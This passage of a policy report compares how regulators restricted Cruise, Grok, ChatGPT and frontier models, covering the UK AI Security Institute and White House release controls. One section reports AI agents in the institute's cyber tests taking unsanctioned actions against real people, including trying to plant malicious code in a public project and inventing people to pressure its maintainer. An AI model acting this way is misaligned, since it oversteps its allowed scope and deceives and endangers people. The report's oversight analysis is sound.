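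Cruise's silence explains only part of the delay. The DMV did not have a clear account of the crash until 13 October, ten days after the first meeting, and it then took another eleven days to act. If it had seen the dragging on 3 October and taken the same eleven days, it would have suspended the permits on 14 October. That date is a rough guess, because Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging was one of the grounds for suspension. If Cruise had disclosed it, the company might have kept its permits, or lost them for the car's behaviour alone.

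#### What the permit made possible

The California DMV was able to suspend Cruise's permits quickly because the company needed permission to put a driverless car on the road. The DMV could withdraw that permission without showing that Cruise had committed an offence or asking a court for an injunction. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four grounds. Two concerned the permit to carry the public: the vehicles were not safe, and the company had misrepresented safety information. The other two concerned the permit for driverless testing. One covers any act or omission that makes testing an unreasonable risk to the public, and the other requires the department to suspend a permit immediately when necessary for public safety.

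Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing, but a request would not have paused the suspension, and police could impound any car the company ran under a suspended permit. The suspension had no end date. To get its permits back, Cruise had to explain the cause of the crash, show that it had tested a fix, and account for the incomplete information it had given. The company therefore could not resume driverless service until it showed that its cars were safe.

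The order did not affect Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver, and it did not apply to Cruise's rival Waymo. By restricting only one company, the DMV avoided the weakness of the 2010 US drilling suspension, which treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed.

The order had no force outside California either, but Cruise had stopped driverless operations everywhere by 27 October, according to *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (Hull and Welch, 2023). No regulator had ordered that, though NHTSA had opened an investigation on 16 October. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software. Cruise said that by January it had also paused supervised and manual driving, and that its chief executive and eleven others, several of them senior, had left.

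Federal penalties came much later and were for poor reporting. In September 2024 NHTSA announced a consent order under which Cruise paid $1.5 million and accepted at least two years of closer monitoring. In November 2024 the company admitted giving NHTSA a false record to influence the agency's investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement to defer prosecution.

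Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than these sums, which were trivial for a subsidiary of General Motors. In December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless service in California, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. It cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the suspension was probably only part of the reason.

### Grok's sexualised images, January 2026

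Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It is available as a separate service and through an account on the social network X, where anyone could ask it to alter a photograph another user had posted. Around the turn of 2026, many people asked it to undress the person in the photograph, and the altered images appeared publicly.

Indonesia and Malaysia, whose governments could block websites without a court's permission, were the first to act against Grok. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI and found their replies inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report harmful images. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X had promised safeguards.

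The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, acted almost as early but could do much less. It contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the duties at issue include assessing the risk of illegal content before changing a service, keeping intimate-image abuse away from UK users, and removing illegal material swiftly.

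If Ofcom suspects a breach, it has to give the company its provisional findings and consider the reply before it decides. Ofcom said such investigations typically take months. It can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, but the legal threshold is high, and Ofcom said it was unlikely to make such requests routinely because of the effect on free expression.

The Act also left out some of the images people made with Grok. It covers search services, publishers of pornography, and services on which users share content with each other. Images that Grok posted on X were covered because other users could see them. Ofcom could not investigate an image that someone made in the separate Grok service and kept there unless it was pornographic. Even then, the relevant duty was to check the viewer's age, which does not protect the person in the picture.

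Other authorities could cover some of what Ofcom could not. On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened an investigation into both X and xAI. It is examining how the companies developed and deployed Grok, and whether they used personal data lawfully to make the images. The European Commission opened a case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later, though only a court could compel the company to comply.

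#### What made X and xAI change Grok

On 9 January, X restricted Grok's image tools on its social network to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. Ofcom (2026) called the new measures "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open.

No regulator in Britain, the EU or California had ordered either change. The first came before any country had blocked Grok, so publicity and the prospect of regulation are the most likely causes. By the second, X faced two national blocks, a formal British investigation, a new Californian one and talk of a UK ban. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reports Musk's reply that the UK wanted to suppress free speech. It is impossible to say which of these pressures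 mattered most, but the Commission's case and the Californian letter came too late to have caused the announcement.

After the early changes, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when the user said those people had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

Ofcom's powers played a larger part in two later changes. X must by law answer Ofcom's information requests and can be fined if it doesn't. Ofcom found from the evidence it gathered that accounts with no proof of age could still see some pornography on X, and X closed the gap. By October 2026 xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had also stopped UK users from viewing, generating or sharing pornography through the separate Grok service. Ofcom had been considering whether to investigate the company over age checks. Neither change followed a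 finding that anyone had broken the law.

On 14 October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom said that it would now decide whether X had complied. It had not yet issued a provisional decision. Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) reports that on 30 October the High Court dismissed separate challenges by X, Meta and TikTok to Ofcom's demands for information. The court held that Ofcom decides what information it needs, as long as its judgment is rational.

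On 6 February it became a crime in Britain to create or request intimate images of someone without their consent. Ofcom (2026) is consulting until 20 January 2027 on a rule that would make platforms remove such images within 48 hours of a report.

### Speed, appeals and lasting effect

| | ChatGPT in Italy | Cruise in California | Grok in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to restriction | At most 10 days after the breach | 22 days after the crash, 11 after the DMV received the full video | No order more than nine months after first contact |
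| What the regulator could stop | Use of personal data from people in Italy | Driverless cars on California's roads | Illegal content on X, but not most images made in the separate Grok service |
| When the company could object | In court, after the ban took effect | At a hearing, after the suspension took effect | Before any decision, then on appeal |
| Lasting effect | Privacy changes survived, fine annulled | Driverless service never resumed | Some safeguards and age checks, case still open |

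Officials in Italy and California acted faster mainly because they could impose restrictions before hearing objections. If the officials are mistaken, this approach harms the company. Had the Garante been wrong about OpenAI, Italians would also have lost ChatGPT for a month without good reason. Under Ofcom's procedure, delay harms the people in the images. Ofcom's caution does protect speech, since blocking X would also silence millions of people who did nothing wrong.

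The right to appeal did little to help the companies in the short term. A court case over the Italian ban would probably have outlasted the ban, and meeting the authority's terms was quicker. OpenAI did win its appeal against the fine, but almost three years after ChatGPT had returned to Italy. Cruise could have had a hearing, but it would have had to defend itself after keeping quiet about the dragging.

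The DMV's power fitted its case best, because California wrote the rules for driverless cars and the danger was a driverless car. Similar control over AI models would first require a law making developers get a permit before release, so that a regulator had a permit to withdraw.

### Whether an ill-fitting power is worth using

Critics of the Italian case can point out that it led to little formal enforcement. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record in its subtitle as "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". An authority that applies privacy law also has to find a problem with the use of personal data before it can act. A model that helps someone write malicious code or plan an attack may raise no such problem, however dangerous it is.

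Vehicle law also had gaps. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu welcomed the suspension but pointed out that the city had earlier asked the California Public Utilities Commission, which shares authority over robotaxis, to require safety standards before letting the companies expand. The commission approved the expansion in August 2023, less than two months before the crash that left a woman underneath one of the cars. The power to stop the cars quickly after the crash did little to help her.

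Regulators with imperfect powers still got results. Italy's Garante had no authority over AI as such, yet within a month it had won privacy controls that OpenAI had not offered before. OpenAI made the changes to get its users back, so counting fines would understate the Garante's influence. Ofcom could not investigate most of what people did with the standalone Grok service, but the service became more restricted while Ofcom was asking questions about it.

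This reply is only partly persuasive, because the concessions mostly followed the wording of the law. Italy got privacy notices and opt-out forms. Ofcom's most clearly documented gain was better age checks for pornography, although the scandal was about people who had never agreed to appear in it. The concessions also cost companies of this size little. A developer that would have to withdraw its best model for months has much more reason to fight, and a regulator relying on a law written for something else is more likely to lose, as the Garante did over jurisdiction. Officials took a similar risk when they used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. The shutdown laws now proposed in the United States are partly meant to avoid that risk.

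The law a regulator acts under also determines what it can demand before the product comes back. The DMV could require Cruise to find out why the car had moved and prove that it had fixed the fault. The Garante could only require OpenAI to handle personal data properly. If it had worried that ChatGPT could help someone build a weapon, it could have looked for a privacy breach and banned the service for that, but it would have had to let ChatGPT return once OpenAI fixed the breach.

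## The UK AI Security Institute: access to models without power over them

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for the British government, but it cannot demand information from developers or fine them for refusing, as Ofcom can with X. Developers have still let it examine many of their models before release, sometimes with safeguards switched off.

By its own account, the AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its leaders have come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. When the UK government founded it in November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, ministers decided it would not certify systems as safe or take responsibility for release decisions. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it in February 2025 but gave it no new powers. In a letter to a committee chair, Kyle (2025) explained that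 the new name reflected its focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he described the institute's testing as "not a barrier to market access".

### How AISI obtains models

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gets unreleased models through voluntary agreements with their developers. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, run jointly with its US counterpart, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. The Microsoft partnership covers high-risk capabilities, safeguards and research on how society can cope with AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given AISI what Whittaker calls deep system access in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier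 AI model security*. For some tests, they let AISI switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests.

AISI does not need permission to test open-weight models, because anyone can download them. In 2026 it found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Events in September 2026 showed how little the voluntary agreements guaranteed. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that similar US organisations did get access. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports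 that later that month AISI faced losing access to new models from both companies. The White House had reportedly asked them to withhold the models from British testers until a US review was complete.

The White House reversed its position after the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied it, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them, so it is unclear whether AISI has received Mythos 5.1. He acknowledged that a country relying on other people's technology cannot count on any arrangement being permanent, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

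Anthropic did not break British law by withholding the model. Refusing AISI risked some bad publicity, while defying the White House risked retaliation from a government that had cut off two of Anthropic's models in June.

### The UK bodies that can give orders

Parliamentarians have repeatedly asked ministers about giving AISI statutory powers. In July 2025, Clark answered in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Lloyd gave the same answer that October, also under the title *AI Security Institute* (2025), and pointed to data protection, competition and equality law.

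This approach works best when a system has a specific use. If an AI tool misreads medical scans, for example, the medicines regulator can act against it as a medical device. A general-purpose model that is unusually good at breaking into computers may not violate any rule these regulators enforce.

The Information Commissioner's Office probably comes closest to having the power to withdraw a chatbot. It can order a company to stop processing personal data, with as little as 24 hours' notice in urgent cases. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary notice to Snap, the owner of Snapchat, over the privacy risks of its My AI chatbot, and warned that Snap might have to stop offering it in the UK. Snap improved its risk assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024 without ordering a halt. An order to stop processing would have to be justified by a data protection problem, as Italy's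 order against OpenAI was.

Ministers have a much broader power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare and existing law is not enough to deal with it. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them. An AI agent that was disabling hospitals might meet the test, but a worrying evaluation result probably would not. The government did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

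No UK body appears to have a ready-made power to order a frontier model withdrawn because its capabilities are dangerous. A British order would also have limited reach, because most frontier developers are American. It might cut off users in the UK while the model kept running elsewhere.

### What happens after a serious finding

AISI usually takes its findings to the developer. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan describes AISI working directly with companies to find and fix vulnerabilities before wide release. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

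AISI also briefs ministers and works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence. It can publish results, although its founding paper limits sharing to what is safe and appropriate. A developer that dislikes a published report can withhold its next model from AISI.

AISI has published unwelcome results despite that risk. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI had already begun releasing Astra, and no one in Britain could have forced it to delay the release.

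A developer can lawfully ignore AISI's findings. If it does, ministers could ask a regulator to look for a breach, raise the matter with Washington or propose a new law. In October, Narayan tried persuasion, telling developers in a speech, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

### Claude Mythos Preview, April and May 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company considered the model too dangerous for general release and offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software.

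The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system to retrieve hidden data. It succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The second kind of test simulated attacks on whole networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did not complete another simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems.

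AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), published in May, reports results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. That version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance, but the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had not finished, and this makes a real improvement more likely. A regulator that cleared the April version would have needed to test the model again a month later.

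The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones because they had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system. Its public advice was mainly for potential victims, whom it urged to install security updates, control access and keep good logs.

There is little evidence that these results affected what developers released. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview before AISI published anything, although AISI may have influenced the decision privately. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, which finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, matching the first version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes sceptics' point that this launch did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. In June Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5,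 which Epoch AI judged modestly better on cyber benchmarks.

### The agents in AISI's own tests, July 2026

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. An AI agent that was supposed to attack a simulated network had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), the evaluation was meant to compare a new network simulation with an existing one. AISI ran seven models on the two simulations, 122 times in total. The agents had not broken out of their test environment, since AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities.

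AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. The breakdown by model was as follows:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed.

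In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found that no harm resulted, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

The behaviour began on 25 July, so AISI took up to three days to notice it. It then ended every run within an hour of the alert and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. No regulator in the earlier cases moved nearly as fast, but AISI needed nobody's consent to switch off agents on its own computers, and it could not have switched off the same models anywhere else.

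AISI told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and they worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and warn users. AISI also contacted other affected parties, published its account, and planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In the account, AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of giving weaker models open internet access and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

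Anthropic and OpenAI worked with AISI on the investigation, but AISI's report mentions no change that either company made to its model. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 weeks later, but press reports attributed that decision to the White House's request rather than to the incident.

Parliament can question AISI about incidents like this, though not always promptly. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that the meeting it had requested in July had not been confirmed until that week.

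### Whether AISI should have statutory powers

Because its status is voluntary, AISI can move quickly, testing a model and publishing the results without hearing the developer's objections first or defending its judgment in court. The Atlantic Council's warning about candour at CAISI applies here too, since a company might be less willing to switch off its safeguards for officials who could then ban the product.

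AISI's early access to Mythos Preview supports this argument. The EU has an AI law and the UK does not, yet the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed months of talks to get access to Mythos 5, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The comparison is imperfect because ENISA does not enforce the EU law against model developers.

Having no power to issue orders may also help AISI recruit. It has hired researchers from leading AI companies by operating, in its own words, "like a startup in the government", and some of them might not want to work for a regulator that spent its time on legal cases. This is a guess, and the government could avoid the problem by giving the power to a different body. That would do less to keep developers candid, because they would know that AISI's findings could still lead to an order.

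The case against voluntary status became stronger in September, when access depended on decisions made in Washington. TNW quotes Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, who wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, by contrast, thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and called any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious".

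There is disagreement about how much a British law could achieve. Parliament could make testing by AISI a condition of selling a model in the UK, which would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate. But if the White House told American developers not to cooperate, many would probably give up the British market, at least for a while, rather than defy their own government. A testing law would therefore help more when a company is reluctant than when the US government is opposed.

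In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) wrote that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, initially with four inspectors. He used this example to argue that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. But the inspectors also had a legal right to enter the mills, and AISI has no equivalent right to examine a model.

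### British proposals for new powers

The government's interest in a law on frontier AI has faded and partly revived. In March 2025, Clark (2025) said in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government still intended to legislate on the most powerful systems. By that summer, ministers were emphasising existing regulators. After developers' own tests caused break-ins in 2026, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September, in *Artificial intelligence update*, about new spending and possible changes to cybersecurity rules, but did not mention a frontier AI bill.

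A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks...* (2026). The government's plans of 12 October included neither. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) proposes only to explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The changes might cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, as well as systems that escape human control.

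In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo, policy lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She added that even the reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as hospitals and utilities. That would leave AISI dependent on developers to tell it what had gone wrong inside their own companies. On 24 October the government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money could pay for more testing, but it does not give AISI a right of access to any model.

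The cyber bill contains something close to an emergency power. As introduced in November 2025, it would let a minister direct the organisations it covers to take specific steps, such as isolating a system, when a cyber threat endangers national security. Those organisations include large data centres, so a direction might help to contain an agent running in Britain, but it would do much less about a model running in the United States. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, an executive at the software company Okta urged the government to consider adding kill switches for AI agents to the bill.

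The most drastic proposal is a private member's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted the bill, published an earlier text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Under that text, individuals could face life imprisonment, and companies a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. After a conviction, a court would also have to order the destruction of the offending model. These penalties might deter a developer, but a trial would take too long to stop a model in an emergency. Private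 members' bills also rarely become law without government support.

ControlAI's draft would make it a crime to recklessly risk creating superintelligence. It would presume a substantial risk if a developer's work had materially improved an AI system's ability to break into computers on its own, an ability AISI measured in Mythos Preview. If the draft became law, prosecutors might use such results as evidence against a developer working in Britain. The developer would then have a strong reason to withhold its models from AISI unless the law also required it to hand them over.

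## The White House's informal control of model releases in 2026

In the spring of 2026 the White House had no more legal power than AISI to decide who could use an AI model. But it directed agencies that bought software from developers, licensed exports and were fighting Anthropic in court, so developers had more to lose by refusing the White House than by refusing AISI. Between April and July, officials persuaded Anthropic to withhold one model from new users and OpenAI to delay the general release of one of its own.

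### The request about Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. Later in April it proposed adding roughly 70 more, and administration officials told the company they opposed the plan. The Wall Street Journal's report, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter. *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026) adds that an administration official, also unnamed, confirmed it on 29 April. Neither account mentions a written order, a deadline or a statute.

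The officials had some reason to worry about security, because a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Some officials also feared, as customers rather than regulators, that Anthropic had too little computing power to serve additional users without hampering the government's own use of the model. A statute would normally limit the grounds on which officials could refuse, but they can make an informal request for any reason.

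Anthropic disputed the point about computing power. A spokesperson said that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was talking to the government about bringing in more organisations, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the White House had "ordered" Anthropic not to expand access and that Anthropic had complied, though he doubted that the White House had any legal authority over the decision. The first-hand reports support only the weaker claim that officials objected.

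Officials later accepted a wider release. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, which carries a Washington Post report from June, says Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations, which officials approved. The company then disclosed that about 50 others already had access. By the officials' account, the company took days to name them, and senior officials began to consider export controls. A person close to Anthropic denied that the company had withheld a partner's name and said the administration first threatened export controls on 12 June. These sources all spoke anonymously and had a stake in the dispute, so it is unclear whether Anthropic broke an agreement or the two sides had understood it differently. A published order would have left less room for that disagreement.

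It is also unclear which foreign organisations the White House kept out. Neither side published the list of 70. One of the 50 later recipients was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, and Anthropic quickly revoked its access. thezvi wrote, without giving a first-hand source, that the European Union was pressing Anthropic to admit important European firms and that the White House was refusing to allow it. At the start of June, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, became the first EU body with access, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026). A month later, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models.

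### Executive Order 14409

President Trump put the government's role in writing on 2 June. A few weeks earlier he had delayed a broader order, saying that he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The version he signed, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives instructions to federal agencies but requires nothing of developers. The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary review with these steps:

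1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials test the model's cyber abilities on classified benchmarks, against a threshold chosen by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
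4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners.

JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes the 30-day period as coming before public release. Under the text of the order, the period comes before release to trusted partners, and the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have exclusive access. A developer could therefore comply with the 30-day period and still not know when it could sell the model to everyone else.

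The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work. The order does not name CAISI, which was already testing models, and gives the head of CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI and crypto czar, had secured an assurance that the order would not create a licensing system, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The assurance is only that the section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export controls. The order also gives nobody a right to sue the government, so a developer could not go to court to enforce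 the 30-day limit.

Commentators disagreed about how much control the order gave the government. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, objected that companies could still release their models, JURIST reports. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but backed by substantial machinery. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order rejects mandatory review but builds the measuring tools that such a system would need. An article in Just Security explains that Trump could not have gone further by decree because a compulsory permit needs a basis in statute, and the order cites none.

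The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not release it. In October, Conner listed two unknowns besides which models it covers: who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second matters to AISI because the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI in September to keep new models from British testers, and outsiders could not check whether the framework called for that or officials had improvised.

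### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

The evidence of White House influence over OpenAI is better, because the company described it publicly. On 26 June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It said it was limiting the launch at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning open access. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements.

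According to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-intelligence company RANE, OpenAI added that it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default" but regarded cooperation as the best way to reach wider access. RANE also says that the government vetted the partners. OpenAI mentioned only sharing the list of partners, which does not necessarily mean that the government approved it. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

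Officials were still writing the voluntary framework when they asked OpenAI to wait, so no one could compare the request with agreed terms. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline, which gave OpenAI an example of what could happen to a developer that fell out with the administration.

thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #4* relays a New York Times report that the administration was pushing Meta to submit its models for review. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already agreed, and Meta said it hoped to sign soon.

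### Whether this was licensing in practice

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the administration created a "de facto licensing system", though he concedes that no single step did so. He thinks that the Fable 5 order made every later request an implied threat, and that officials now decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

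The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached almost the same conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the foundation, had advised the Trump administration on AI, so the criticism is not limited to the president's opponents.

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission to act and faces a penalty if it acts without it. Officials gave something like permission when they approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations and cleared GPT-5.6. They may also have imposed a penalty. One official told the Washington Post that Anthropic "dug their own grave" and accused the company of not complying with the voluntary testing regime, which was not yet fully in force. If the official was describing the administration's real motive, it punished Anthropic over testing that was supposed to be voluntary.

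Other facts fit the theory less well. Mondaq reports that Anthropic showed Fable 5 to the government before releasing it, but there is no sign that it had to wait for approval. Officials acted against the model only after Amazon reported a security weakness in it. No developer is known to have refused a request outright, so the consequences of doing so are unknown.

Conner's description is therefore plausible, but it rests on evidence from two companies over a few months. "Licensing" also implies more formal procedure than the arrangement provides. An applicant for a licence can usually find out what the standard is, when to expect a decision and where to appeal. When the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits, it listed its legal grounds and told the company how to request a hearing. OpenAI had no published standard to meet and no formal decision to appeal. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls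 the result a "shadow AI policy", made through interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

In April, Anthropic could only guess how likely an order was and how much it would lose if one came. After 12 June, OpenAI could see that an order was possible and could shut down a flagship product in an evening. A request with the same wording would therefore have carried more weight in late June than in April.

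### When a request becomes coercion

Under the First Amendment, American officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it, but they may not threaten it to suppress speech. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to warn the public about obscene books. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but it sent a wholesaler at least 35 notices listing titles it considered objectionable for young people. In the notices, the commission reminded the firm that it could recommend prosecutions, and a police officer usually called afterwards to ask what the firm had done. The wholesaler stopped selling the titles, and four publishers sued.

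The state argued that the notices were only advice. The Court ruled against it by eight votes to one, observing that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". The wholesaler's compliance was not voluntary, even though it would have broken no law by ignoring the notices.

The Court gave a fuller test in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator, which supervised insurers doing business with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. After a school shooting in 2018, she allegedly told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. She also published letters urging banks and insurers to consider the reputational risks of dealing with such groups. Several insurers cut ties with the NRA.

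The Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA's claim proceed. A plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that someone could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of adverse government action made to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. Courts consider four factors, none of which is decisive on its own: the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

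The NRA won on that point but did not get damages. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful.

#### Proving that the pressure caused the harm

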